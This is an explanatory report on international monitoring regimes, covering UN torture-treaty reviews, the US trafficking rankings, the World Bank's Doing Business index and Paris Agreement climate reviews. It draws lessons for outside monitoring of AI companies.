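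The committee also sends the government written questions, called a list of issues. Traditionally it did this after receiving the report, but under a simplified procedure that most parties now use, the questions come first and the answers serve as the report. According to a Leiden Law Blog post on the same procedure at the UN's child rights committee, it reduces paperwork and lets the experts direct attention to the most important issues. The procedure also makes evasion easier to see, because readers can compare each answer with the question. By contrast, every company of a given type gets the same questions in the G7 questionnaire, regardless of what is already known about the company.

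The experts then question the state's delegation in public, usually over two days. For Argentina's review in November 2025, three hours were scheduled on a Wednesday morning for the experts' questions and three on Thursday afternoon for the delegation's replies. The UN broadcasts these meetings online.

The committee then adopts its concluding observations, a public document that lists progress, concerns and recommendations. It selects a few urgent recommendations and asks the government to report on them within about a year. A committee member analyses the reply and writes back about what is still missing. In April 2026 the committee discussed replies from Jordan, Spain and Turkmenistan, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Adopts Reports on Follow-Up to Concluding Observations and Reprisals* (2026). The government addresses the remaining recommendations in its next full report.

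### Chile in 2009 and 2018

Chile's fifth report was due in 2005. The Government of Chile's *Fifth periodic reports of States parties due in 2005* (2007) is dated 19 January 2007, and the committee did not discuss it until May 2009, after an exchange of written questions and answers.

One dispute was whether Chile had properly made torture a crime. At the first meeting, an expert called for a law that explicitly defined the offence (UN Geneva, 2009). A Chilean delegate answered that the country already met its obligation because existing law punished all the acts in the treaty's definition (UN Committee against Torture, 2009).

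The UN's expert committee disagreed, finding in *Concluding observations of the Committee against Torture* (2009) that Chile's definition of torture still fell short of the treaty despite earlier recommendations, and that the criminal code did not cover attempted torture. The committee asked Chile to report within a year on five topics, including a 1978 decree that granted an amnesty for crimes committed under the military dictatorship.

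Chile replied in July 2011, about a year late. Its next full report was due in May 2013 but arrived more than three years late, so the second review took place in July 2018, nine years after the first. By then Chile had passed a law that specifically criminalised torture. UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Examines Chile’s Report* (2018) records that the Chilean delegation presented the law as an achievement. Readers can use the UN Committee against Torture's *Concluding observations on the sixth periodic report of Chile* (2018) to compare the law with what the experts had requested.

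| What the committee asked for in 2009 | What it found in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Criminalise all acts of torture covered by the treaty | A 2016 law largely matched the treaty's definition but left out torture meant to intimidate a third party |
| Abolish the time limit for prosecuting torture | Still in force, except where torture amounted to a crime against humanity |
| Repeal the 1978 amnesty decree | Still in force, though Chile said its courts did not apply it |
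| Limit the powers of military courts | Civilians could no longer be tried there, but the courts' powers were still too broad |
| Create a national human rights institute | Established by a law of November 2009 |
| Create a body to inspect places of detention | A bill was under discussion, but no body existed |
| End the 50-year secrecy of victims' testimony about the dictatorship | Still in force |

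The committee formally assessed the five topics chosen for follow-up and found that Chile had not carried out the recommendation on the amnesty and had partly carried out the other four. Because the assessment starts from earlier recommendations, a government cannot win approval by replacing an unmet demand with a better-written plan. A monitoring report on AI companies would need something close to this, but the AI Safety Index has no comparable step.

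The experts also noticed that, under Chile's new law, torture intended to destroy a victim's personality or willpower carried three to five years in prison, while basic torture carried five to ten. They would have missed this if they had checked only whether Chile had a law against torture.

Some of the committee's evidence came from the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, a separate UN body whose members visited detention centres in Chile in April 2016. Chile asked for the subcommittee's report to be published, and the committee used it to describe ill-treatment and collective punishment at a juvenile centre in Santiago. For many other topics, the committee relied on Chile's own figures or on reports from groups it did not name, which readers cannot easily check.

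Chile reported 1,042 court cases for torture and ill-treatment between January 2009 and May 2018. Courts had dismissed 599 of them, and no prison sentence had exceeded three years. The committee could not tell why so many cases had failed. Readers also cannot tell from these figures whether torture had become more or less common, because more cases might mean more abuse or greater confidence among victims that someone would listen.

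The committee probably contributed to the 2016 law. It had asked for a better definition more than once, Chile had denied needing one, and Chile later cited the law to the committee as evidence of progress. But seven years had passed, and the committee was not the only body pressing for change. In 2005, for instance, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had ordered Chile to restrict its military courts, a subject that the 2016 law also covers.

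Close timing between a review and a new law can also mislead. In May 2009 the committee urged Chile to pass a bill on genocide and crimes against humanity, and the law followed on 26 June. The bill was already well under way when the experts met, but anyone counting laws passed soon after a review would record it as a success.

### Comparing 154 countries

In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), political scientists Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons looked for an effect among 154 parties to the convention. They compared the parties' reviews between 1988 and 2014 with their human rights scores two years later.

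These scores are statistical estimates that combine several sources on torture and related abuses into one number for each country and year. A higher score means better protection. The scale has no natural unit, so nobody can convert a rise of 0.2 into a number of people spared from torture.

Simply comparing reviewed countries with the rest would be unfair, because governments largely decide whether to report. Those that do may already have better courts or more capable ministries. Creamer and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each country was to be reviewed, given what they knew about it, and used these probabilities to weight the data. In the simplest form of this method, a reviewed country's weight is 1 divided by its probability of review:

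- with an 80% chance of review, the weight is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25
- with a 20% chance of review, the weight is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

The unlikely case counts four times as much because it represents similar countries that were not reviewed. The researchers weight unreviewed countries in the same way, based on their chance of not being reviewed. If the probabilities are right, the two weighted groups should resemble each other on everything the researchers measured.

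One review was associated with a score about 0.149 higher, a difference barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review was associated with a rise of about 0.234, or about 0.7 for three additional reviews if that rate held.

Creamer and Simmons thus offer some support for reviewing the same actors repeatedly, but little for expecting much from a single review. Chile fits this pattern, since it rejected the committee's criticism in one review and had largely accepted it by the next. However, the countries with many reviews may be those whose governments are stable and cooperative enough to keep sending reports, and they might have improved anyway.

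Weighting can remove this problem only where researchers have measured the relevant difference. Suppose a new justice minister is determined to stop police violence. She sends an overdue report to Geneva and starts dismissing abusive officers in the same year. The country's score would rise after its review even if the review had no effect, and weighting could not correct for this because no dataset records how determined the minister was.

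Creamer and Simmons tested how sensitive their result was to unmeasured differences between reviewed and unreviewed countries. In this kind of test, researchers assume that such a difference exists and recalculate the effect as they increase its size. The test can indicate how large a difference would have to be to cancel the finding, but it cannot rule out that such a difference exists.

Random assignment would solve the problem, and researchers have used it in laboratory games about climate pledges, but governments are unlikely to let chance decide whether they face questions about torture. The committee could partly solve it by reviewing the reports in its queue in random order. Researchers could then compare countries reviewed early with similar ones still waiting, though the comparison would not cover governments that never report.

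Oona Hathaway and Emilie Hafner-Burton argued that human rights treaties in general had done little to improve rights because enforcement was weak. Newer findings that link reporting to better rights weaken that argument but do not refute it. The main studies, one on torture and one on women's rights, are both by Creamer and Simmons, so confirmation by another team would be valuable.

### How a review might reach a police station

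The committees cannot fine governments, so they have to rely on other people to influence them. Creamer and Simmons argue that reviews give groups inside a country information that they use to press their government. A campaigner can quote the experts' criticism, a newspaper can report that the government faced awkward questions in Geneva, and a legislator can turn a recommendation into a bill.

They looked for signs of this in Latin America and found that civil society groups took part through shadow reports, the press covered the reviews, and legislators worked on laws against torture. This makes the theory more plausible, because the reviews could hardly have created domestic pressure if nobody in the country had noticed them. The evidence does not measure how much abuse the pressure prevented.

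Latin America may also be an unusually favourable setting. Many of its countries have human rights movements that gained experience opposing dictatorships, and a regional court that can issue binding judgments. The theory depends on people being free to criticise their government. In 2026 the committee raised reports that Pakistan had subjected human rights defenders, journalists and lawyers to torture and other reprisals, according to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026). Publication alone is likely to achieve much less where the people who would use a review are in danger.

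Creamer and Simmons (2020), in *The Proof is in the Process*, broadened the explanation to four mechanisms, which they documented across several treaties, countries and years:

- **Elite socialization.** Officials who prepare reports and defend them before experts may come to accept the treaty's standards as their own.
- **Learning and capacity building.** Ministries have to gather information, and may discover gaps in their laws or records. Companies described a similar benefit from completing the G7 questionnaire.
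- **Domestic mobilization.** Campaigners, journalists and opposition politicians use the review to demand change.
- **Law development.** The committee's statements clarify what a treaty requires, and lawyers and judges can rely on them. In 2009, for example, the committee pointed Chile to its published view that amnesties for torturers violate the convention.

The first two could work inside an AI company, whose engineers and managers might also learn from having to explain themselves to informed outsiders. Domestic mobilization is harder to reproduce because an AI company has no voters, although its employees, customers, investors and local legislators could use a critical report. Law development would require a stable body to interpret the same commitments year after year, but the companies' own frameworks change often and differ from one another.

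### Late reports, missing reports and a growing queue

At the end of 2017, 25 of the convention's 162 parties had never filed a first report and another 37 were late with a subsequent one, so 38% were behind. That share had barely changed by 1 May 2026, when 25 first reports and 40 later ones were overdue among 176 parties, or 37%.

Some governments are decades late with their reports. The UN Committee against Torture's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2025) lists Mali's first report as due in March 2000 and still missing. Eswatini sent its first report between August 2025 and May 2026, more than 20 years late. Small or poor states may lack the staff to write a long legal report, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because Malta has owed a report since 2000, Hungary since 2010 and Canada since 2022.

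The committee has tried to make reporting easier. It offered the simplified procedure to the Dominican Republic, Lesotho and Mali because their first reports were so late. They accepted in 2018 and 2019, but none had filed a report by May 2026.

The committee's stronger option is to review a country even without a report from its government. The experts set a date, use whatever evidence they can get from UN bodies, campaign groups and public records, and issue conclusions as usual. The government can still send a delegation to answer them. The committee did this with Cabo Verde in 2016, Antigua and Barbuda in 2017 and Nigeria in 2021.

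This makes it harder for a government to avoid the criticism that more cooperative governments face. It does not necessarily persuade governments to cooperate, however. Cabo Verde's next report was due in 2020 and Antigua and Barbuda's in 2021, and neither had arrived by May 2026. Experts may also have less evidence without official figures on prisoners, complaints and convictions. The Future of Life Institute likewise grades AI companies that ignore its survey, but it cannot offer them an equivalent of a formal hearing.

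Governments that do report now wait a long time for a review. In the year to 1 May 2026, the committee received 11 reports and reviewed eight countries, leaving 52 reports in the queue. At that pace, it would take six and a half years to clear the queue even if no more reports arrived. The wait would be longer if more governments reported as they promised. Another 65 reports are overdue, and if they all arrived at once, the queue would grow to 117 and take almost 15 years to clear.

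Chile submitted its seventh report on 14 November 2022, according to the date of receipt on the Government of Chile's *Seventh periodic report submitted by Chile under article 19 of the Convention* (2023). Four years later it was still waiting for its review. The committee had scheduled Moldova, Norway, Belize and Angola for its session of 16 November to 4 December 2026, according to Sociedad Noticias' *ONU revisará a cuatro países por cumplimiento contra la tortura* (2026). Belize's previous review was in 1993. Gaps this long interrupt the repetition that seems to matter most in Creamer and Simmons's results, and they make it easy for a new government to blame its predecessors.

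The pandemic created part of the backlog, and the UN's shortage of cash has made it worse. The torture committee held two sessions instead of three in the year to May 2026, each a week shorter than planned, and lost five weeks of meetings in all. ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, a compilation by the International Service for Human Rights, a nonprofit in Geneva, describes the wider damage:

| Measure | Figure |
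|---|---|
| Meeting time lost by all treaty committees in 2025 | 28 weeks, or about 30% |
| Country reviews delayed in 2025 | 39 |
| Reports awaiting review by all treaty committees, January 2026 | 332 |
| Cut to the UN human rights office's approved regular budget for 2026 | $25.28 million |
| Share of that 2026 budget the office had received by 9 February | 20% |

Governments are also submitting fewer reports, according to UN Geneva's (2026) account of a meeting of the committee on economic, social and cultural rights. They may have less reason to meet a deadline when nobody will read the report for years.

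The governments under review also approve and pay for the UN's budget, and they can weaken the committees by paying late, even without intending to. A body that monitored AI companies would have far fewer actors to review, perhaps a few dozen, so a modest staff could prevent a backlog of this size. But it would have the same weakness if it depended on those companies or their home governments for annual funding.

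### Governments reviewing each other

The Universal Periodic Review, run by the UN Human Rights Council, covers every UN member, including countries that have not joined the torture convention. Other governments, rather than independent experts, ask the questions, and the country under review decides which of their recommendations to accept. Every government both reviews others and is reviewed, which helps explain why participation is much better than under the treaties. But diplomats have reasons to spare their allies and embarrass their rivals, and some of their recommendations are easier to check than others. About a fifth concern ratifying treaties, according to UPR Info (2026), a Geneva nonprofit that follows the process. Ratification is simple to verify, though it only commits the government to comply. The two systems can support each other, since diplomats can press a government to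 join a treaty and the treaty's experts can then examine its conduct in detail. Both are short of money. In December 2025 a senior UN human rights official warned that funding and staff levels would drastically limit the secretariat's ability to hold the 2026 reviews on schedule, according to ISHR.

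## The US trafficking report: public rankings with sanctions attached

Every year the US State Department grades more than 180 governments, including its own, on their efforts against human trafficking, which covers forced labour, forced prostitution and similar exploitation. Governments that get the lowest grade in its *Trafficking in Persons Report* can lose American aid and American support for international loans, whereas the UN's torture committee can only criticise governments.

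Countries became much more likely to outlaw trafficking once the department graded them, especially if the grade was bad. Aid seems to explain little of this. Whether the grades reduced trafficking is much less certain. Senior diplomats have reportedly raised some grades against the advice of the department's experts. The World Bank ranked countries' business regulation in a similar way, but abandoned the ranking after an inquiry into altered data.

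### Standards, tiers and penalties

Congress created the grading system in the Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000, which sets four minimum standards. A government must prohibit and punish trafficking. Its penalties for the gravest sex trafficking must match those for crimes such as rape, and its penalties for all severe trafficking must be strict enough to deter it. Finally, the government must make serious and sustained efforts to eliminate trafficking. The State Department judges those efforts by twelve criteria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report* (2019). A government can largely meet the first three standards by rewriting its criminal code.

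The department then places each government in one of four groups:

- **Tier 1:** the government meets the minimum standards
- **Tier 2:** it falls short but is making significant efforts
- **Tier 2 Watch List,** added in 2004: it is making efforts but needs special scrutiny, for example because the number of victims is very large or growing
- **Tier 3:** it falls short and is not making significant efforts

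A government that spends two years in a row on the watch list drops to Tier 3 automatically, unless it earns an upgrade or the department grants a waiver. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on 2024 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2024) points out that the tiers rank governments' efforts, not how common trafficking is. So a country with a serious trafficking problem can be in Tier 1.

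The U.S. Code's *Actions against governments failing to meet minimum standards* makes it American policy to withhold aid from Tier 3 governments, except for humanitarian and trade-related aid. The president can waive the penalties, and often does. EconoTimes' *U.S. Restricts FY 2027 Aid and Lending Over Trafficking Standards* (2026) describes the decision of 20 November 2026, which covered 20 countries and territories. The president exempted Cambodia and Laos from every penalty, and five others, including Afghanistan and Venezuela, from the restrictions on loans. American representatives at the International Monetary Fund and the development banks must oppose most loans to the remaining 13. Several of these, such as Iran and North Korea, had little to lose because they were already under heavy American sanctions.

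### How Oman came to outlaw trafficking

In *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017), Duke University political scientist Judith Kelley studied how governments react to their grades. She used 90 interviews, a survey of campaign groups and thousands of leaked cables from American embassies, which record what officials said in private. One of her 15 detailed cases is *Oman* (2017).

Foreigners made up most of Oman's private workforce in the early 2000s, and the country's sponsorship system left many of them under their employers' complete control. The State Department put Oman in Tier 2 in 2005, on the watch list in 2006 and in Tier 3 in 2007. The government publicly rejected the Tier 3 grade, but its officials privately took notes on what the Americans wanted and asked the embassy for examples of anti-trafficking laws. An expert paid by the United States commented on their draft law.

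Oman had still not passed the law by June 2008, so the department kept the country in Tier 3. Omani officials were furious, and the embassy reported that they were willing to risk the whole relationship. In October the United States relented and in effect moved Oman up to the watch list in return for a promise to pass the law quickly. Oman passed it in November, almost unchanged from a draft the expert had approved.

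The timing and the wording leave little doubt that the grading influenced the law. Sanctions probably mattered much less. In all the cables, Kelley found only one Omani reaction to the threat of sanctions, and the embassy had immediately recommended a waiver. The embassy was also managing $1.04 billion in arms sales to Oman, which the United States had its own reasons to protect. Omani officials worried more about embarrassing the sultan, who was visiting Europe when the 2008 report appeared. A business leader feared for trade and investment.

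Oman also opened a shelter for victims and ran awareness campaigns, but progress stalled after the country settled in Tier 2. Kelley concluded that the government had been trying to improve its rating rather than the underlying conditions.

### The effect on laws in other countries

Oman may be unusual. Kelley chose countries with plenty of cables about trafficking, and her methods appendix, *Case selection and methodology* (2017), shows that they had improved more than other countries on average. A broader test comes from Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), who examined about 160 countries between 2000 and 2011. (Beth Simmons also co-wrote the study of reviews under the torture convention.)

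They recorded when each country fully outlawed trafficking, which meant banning both sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children, with minimum sentences of three to five years. They could compare graded countries with ungraded ones because the first report, in 2001, covered only 79 countries. Until 2009 the State Department left out countries where it lacked reliable evidence of a significant problem, defined as more than 100 cases.

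Among countries that had not yet outlawed trafficking, those graded in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so in a given year as similar countries that were not graded. The likelihood also varied with the grade.

| Grade | Share of all grades | Likelihood of outlawing trafficking in a given year, compared with ungraded countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18% | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | About 50% | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
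| Watch list | 21% | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 11% | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The ranges come from two versions of the analysis with different control variables. The Tier 2 estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. After a country first fell to the watch list or Tier 3, its chance of passing a law showed no clear change in the first year but roughly doubled by the third, which makes sense because legislation takes time.

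Kelley and Simmons found that American aid on its own had little effect. Countries that received no aid were still about twice as likely to pass a new law when they were graded, though this estimate is less certain. Countries that passed laws did not receive more aid afterwards. In *Human Trafficking* (2017), an excerpt from her book, Kelley adds that poor grades do not predict less foreign investment, aid or trade.

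A grader without power might not have had the same effect. The United States has embassies around the world and can offer governments weapons, trade deals and diplomatic support, so those governments have reasons to care about its opinion even when it waives the sanctions. AI companies have no comparable relationship with the nonprofit that grades them.

Some of the changes credited to the grades may have had other causes. During the same period, countries adopted a UN protocol that requires them to outlaw trafficking. Kelley and Simmons took ratification into account, and their main results held when they left out either EU members, which had separate obligations, or the first four years of grading. They also checked whether the State Department had given bad grades to countries that were about to pass laws anyway. It had apparently done so with Jordan, to speed up a delayed law, but bad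 grades generally went to more corrupt and less democratic countries, where new laws should have been harder to pass.

The researchers acknowledge that their statistics cannot prove a cause. For example, a government that starts sharing information about trafficking may enter the report sooner, but it may also already be planning a law. The researchers also relied partly on the State Department's reports to determine which countries had outlawed trafficking, so they may have been more likely to miss laws in countries the department did not cover.

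### Laws are easier to count than victims

Kelley and Simmons measured new laws because laws are easier to observe than victims. In 2014 the State Department reported that authorities had identified about 44,000 victims in the previous year, but estimated that the true number could be as high as 20 million. If so, authorities had found roughly one victim in 450. As with Chile's torture cases, a higher count does not necessarily mean more abuse. In *Case studies* (2017), Kelley therefore assesses what governments did and does not try to estimate the effect on trafficking itself.

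A law can still be a useful first step, because prosecutors need one. Kelley and Simmons cite research suggesting that trafficking between countries is less likely when laws are strictly enforced. Oman's courts convicted 12 sex traffickers in the period covered by the U.S. State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025), compared with two about a decade earlier. This increase does not show whether employers and traffickers exploit fewer people.

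### Diplomats overrule the experts

A small State Department office that specialises in trafficking recommends the grades. Diplomats responsible for relations with each region can object, and senior officials settle the disputes. According to Reuters (2015), the specialists usually won more than half of these disputes, but in 2015 they won only three of 17. In the other 14, governments got better grades than the specialists had recommended.

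One was Malaysia, which moved up from Tier 3 to the watch list even though its trafficking convictions had fallen from nine to three in a year. Congress had just barred the president from using new negotiating powers to make trade deals with Tier 3 countries, and Malaysia was part of a 12-country deal that the Obama administration badly wanted. The specialists also opposed Cuba's upgrade, which came as the United States and Cuba reopened their embassies. The State Department denied that politics had influenced the grades.

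Oman benefited too. In April 2015 the specialists and the regional diplomats agreed to move it down to the watch list. Oman protested, and advisers to Secretary of State John Kerry held up the whole report, Reuters found. The report came out five weeks later than usual with Oman still in Tier 2, although it stated that Oman had reduced its already minimal law enforcement efforts.

The ban on trade deals was supposed to put pressure on countries such as Malaysia, but it also gave American officials a reason to raise Malaysia's grade. When the grader wants something from a country, a heavier penalty makes it harder to grade that country honestly. The department could reduce this problem by publishing the specialists' recommendation beside the final grade. Senior officials could still overrule the specialists, but they would have to defend the difference in public.

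*Human Trafficking* (2016), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the State Department had not clearly explained some grades and changes of grade. The auditors also recommended that the department assess whether its trafficking report was effective, and the department agreed, according to The Simons Center's *GAO recommends State improve TIP report*. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, now requires the department to explain each change of grade by linking it to concrete actions the country's government took or failed to take. Two further acts, signed in January 2019, somewhat reduced the department's discretion over grades, according to the Congressional Research Service.

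More recently, the trafficking office has had too few people to do the grading. In 2025 the department cut the office's staff by 71%, BusinessDay reported. PACT's *Inside the 2025 TIP Report* (2025) records that the department published that year's edition on 29 September, three months after the legal deadline and without the usual launch by the secretary of state. The U.S. State Department's *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2026) is dated 8 October, 100 days after the deadline. The office had only an acting director in February 2026, when ATEST (2026), a coalition of anti-trafficking groups, sent it comments for the report.

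A smaller office has less time to check what embassies and governments report, and is in a weaker position in disputes with diplomats. When a report is late, governments also have less time to act on their grades before the department starts work on the next one. The delays do not prove, however, that the grades have become less accurate.

### The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking

The World Bank ranked up to 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to do things like start a company, obtain permits and pay taxes. A low rank carried no penalty, but politicians cared about the rankings. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th to 20th by 2018, and Russia reached 28th in the 2020 edition. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in 2020. The Bank collected data for India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms in those two cities could raise the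 whole country's rank.

Some of these reforms probably helped businesses, but a better rank was weak evidence that they had. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared how long procedures should legally have taken, according to *Doing Business*, with how long firms said they took, and found that the two were only weakly related. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by shortening a procedure on paper, even if few firms followed it as written.

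The Bank suspended the ranking in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were seeking China's support for a capital increase. China stayed in 78th place instead of falling to 85th. WilmerHale also found irregularities in Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition. The Bank's former chief executive disputed the findings about her role.

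The Bank ended *Doing Business* when it released these findings. A panel of outside academics had also criticised the Bank for selling governments advice on improving their scores while it was grading them. A few days after the report ended, Kelley argued on the political science site Good Authority that governments have more reason to game a scorecard as it becomes more prominent.

The replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate, and does not combine them into an overall ranking. It surveys businesses as well as legal experts, so a government gains less from changing a rule that officials then ignore. It also publishes detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. They could then detect an arithmetic error or a hidden change in the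 formula, but not an answer that someone altered before publication. The Bank still grades the governments that own it.

### When conduct changes along with the grade

Malaysia's early experience shows that a ranking can change more than the item it measures. According to Kelley's *Malaysia* (2017), while the country was considering an anti-trafficking law, its attorney general complained to the American embassy that passing one would be "just a process to raise our status". Malaysia passed the law in May 2007, but the State Department still put Malaysia in Tier 3 that year, partly to keep pressure on the country to implement it.

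Malaysia moved up to the watch list in 2008, then fell back to Tier 3 in 2009. This time the department wanted prosecutions, particularly over allegations that immigration officials were trafficking Burmese refugees to the Thai border. Malaysian authorities soon arrested nine people, including five immigration officials. The head of the UN refugee agency's office in Malaysia then reported that trafficking to the border had effectively stopped. The US Senate had also taken up the case, so the grade was not the only source of pressure.

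Malaysia and Oman both wanted a better grade, but Oman could get one by promising a law, while Malaysia had to show that it was enforcing one. Malaysia also had people at home who could use the grade. The opposition party quoted the grade against the government, newspapers covered it widely, and an active campaign group, Tenaganita, ran shelters and knew what was happening to victims. Oman had few such groups, and its government used the media to attack the report. Even in a freer country, a ranking may have little effect on public opinion. In *Do international rankings affect public opinion?*, Cavari, Efrat and Yair (2024) found in a survey experiment in Israel that citizens responded to rankings selectively.

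The pressure on Malaysia worked less well for forced labour. When a recruitment agency held 140 Bangladeshi workers against their will, the government treated the case as a labour dispute because it did not want to admit publicly to trafficking on that scale. Malaysia amended its law in 2010 to cover coerced labour and made its first arrests for labour trafficking. The State Department moved it back up to the watch list that year. Enforcement then lagged, and by 2014 Malaysia was in Tier 3 again.

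## The Paris Agreement: common tables, expert review and no penalties

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate pledge and reports every two years on its progress. Experts review the reports, and other governments can question the country in public. But the rules forbid the reviewers from judging whether a pledge is ambitious enough, and a country that misses its pledge faces no penalty.

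The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) supplies part of this missing judgment in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*. In October 2026 it estimated that even if governments kept all their current pledges, the world would emit 16 billion tonnes more greenhouse gas in 2035 than the best path still open to 1.5°C of warming allows. A laboratory experiment suggests that reviews lead people to promise more, but have a smaller and less certain effect on what they do.

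### From the pledge to the stocktake

Governments must submit a new pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. They must also pursue policies to achieve it, but the Agreement does not legally require them to meet it. They choose what kind of target to set. One country may promise to cut its total emissions, while another promises to emit less per unit of economic output, which lets its emissions rise as its economy grows.

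The first two-yearly reports were due by 31 December 2024, and many governments missed the deadline. The second are due by 31 December 2026. Each report lists the country's emissions and describes its progress towards its pledge. Rich countries must also list the climate finance they have given to poorer ones. Each country chooses its own indicators of progress but must give a baseline and the latest value for each.

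Governments agreed on common tables for these figures in Glasgow in 2021. A reader comparing methane from farming in Brazil and Australia can look in the same place in both reports, which is impossible with the free-text answers that AI companies gave to the first G7 questionnaire. The tables are less helpful for comparing progress, because two countries with different kinds of targets may have no indicator in common.

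Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet a requirement can use a looser version of it. For example, they can report on three greenhouse gases instead of seven, and start their yearly figures in 2020 instead of 1990. Each government decides whether it needs this flexibility, but it must explain what it cannot do and estimate when it will improve. The least developed countries and small island states can also choose when to report, so a missing report from one of them is not necessarily late.

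A team of experts from other countries then reviews the report. They check whether it follows the reporting rules, consider the country's progress and identify what the country should improve in its next report. They can ask the government for more information, but they rely mostly on what it provides. Outsiders can partly check a national inventory against satellite data and independent estimates of fuel use, but few can independently measure how well an AI company guards its model weights.

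After the review, other governments can send the country written questions, then ask more when it presents its report at a public session. Campaign groups can watch the session but not ask questions, so awkward facts are harder to raise than under the torture convention.

Every five years, governments also hold a global stocktake of their collective progress. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023, and the next is due in 2028. The stocktake is meant to inform the next round of pledges, but because it is collective, no government has to answer for its own share of the shortfall.

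### What the reviewers may not judge

The reporting rules, which governments adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018, forbid the expert reviewers to make political judgments. The experts also may not review:

- whether a country's pledge, or the indicators it chose, are adequate
- whether its domestic policies are adequate
- whether it has given enough support to poorer countries
- whether a developing country really needed the flexibility it used

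Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and is on course for 105 million in 2030, but has pledged only to stay below 120 million. The reviewers could correct errors in its inventory and confirm that it was on course to keep its pledge, but they could not tell readers that the country would keep the pledge without doing anything.

This problem is common. Joeri Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London and an author of the *Emissions Gap Report*, noted that the countries on track for their pledges typically have targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. A report that compares conduct only with promises therefore favours governments that promise little. California's AI law similarly favours developers with vague safety frameworks.

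The Agreement has a compliance committee, which can take up a case when a government has not submitted a pledge or a mandatory report, but it cannot punish anyone and does not examine what a pledge contains. In Bovens's terms, under the Paris system each government faces several forums that can question it but have little power to judge it and none to impose sanctions.

The main defence of this arrangement is that governments would not have accepted a stricter one. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, said the Agreement's architects knew that strong enforcement such as trade sanctions "wouldn't be feasible". Governments may also report more honestly when an unflattering figure cannot cost them money. Companies made a similar argument when they opposed a ranking of the G7 reports.

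### Late pledges and the American withdrawal

A system without penalties depends on governments taking part. Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that by September 2025 only 60 countries, responsible for 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced a pledge with a target for cutting emissions. UNEP's October 2026 report drew on new pledges from about two thirds of all countries. The rest were more than a year late or had left the Agreement.

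The United States left the Agreement in January 2026, a year after giving notice. The Agreement no longer requires it to submit a pledge or a report every two years, and the other parties can no longer question it through the Agreement's review. According to Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies, the withdrawal effectively invalidated all American targets. This was the main reason the project's 2025 estimate of warming under governments' pledges and long-term targets rose from 2.1°C to 2.2°C.

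The withdrawal shows that a reporting system can do little when a large participant wants to leave. Penalties would not necessarily have worked better, because a government that expected them might have left earlier or never joined.

### How UNEP calculates the emissions gap

UNEP is not bound by the limits on the Paris reviewers, so it can compare pledges with what the climate goals require. It calculates the gap in pledges by subtracting the emissions consistent with a temperature goal from the emissions expected if countries keep their pledges. The gap in policies is the difference between the emissions expected under current policies and those expected under the pledges.

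Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a climate blog's copy of UNEP's summary, contains enough figures for a reader to approximate the gap in pledges for 2035. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, measured as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Countries' pledges would cut this by 11% to 15% by 2035. UNEP's published gap includes pledges that some governments make on condition of outside help, so the calculation here uses the deeper cut of 15%. The lowest path still available for 1.5°C requires a cut of 45%:

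58.4 × 0.85 = 49.6 billion tonnes if countries keep their pledges

58.4 × 0.55 = 32.1 billion tonnes on the 1.5°C path

49.6 − 32.1 = 17.5 billion tonnes too much

UNEP's own figure is 16 billion tonnes. For a path that keeps warming below 2°C, which requires a 24% cut, the same method gives a gap of about 5 billion tonnes, while UNEP puts it at 6 billion. The differences probably arise because UNEP calculates the gaps from its scenarios rather than from the rounded percentages.

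The two kinds of gap are easier to compare in degrees of warming by the end of the century. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) gives UNEP's estimate for current pledges, and Rogelj gives the other two estimates. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, has similar results.

| If governments | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
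|---|---|---|
| Continue with current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their long-term targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |

UNEP estimates that keeping the current pledges would avoid only 0.2°C of warming and leave warming 1.1°C above the 1.5°C goal. A monitor that checked only whether countries kept these pledges would therefore miss most of the shortfall. Meeting the long-term targets, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, would avoid much more warming, but it will be decades before anyone can check whether countries have met them.

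The policy gap still matters because many countries need stronger policies to meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges, as Rogelj noted. The Paris rules allow reviewers to point out this kind of shortfall because it concerns governments' own promises.

### A smaller gap that was not progress

In the 2025 edition, UNEP put the 2035 gap for 1.5°C at 23 billion tonnes, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025). The new figure of 16 billion is almost a third lower, but UNEP measured it against a different benchmark. The old 1.5°C path assumed that countries would begin cutting emissions in 2020. They did not, and UNEP concluded that the world could no longer stay on a path that exceeds 1.5°C only slightly.

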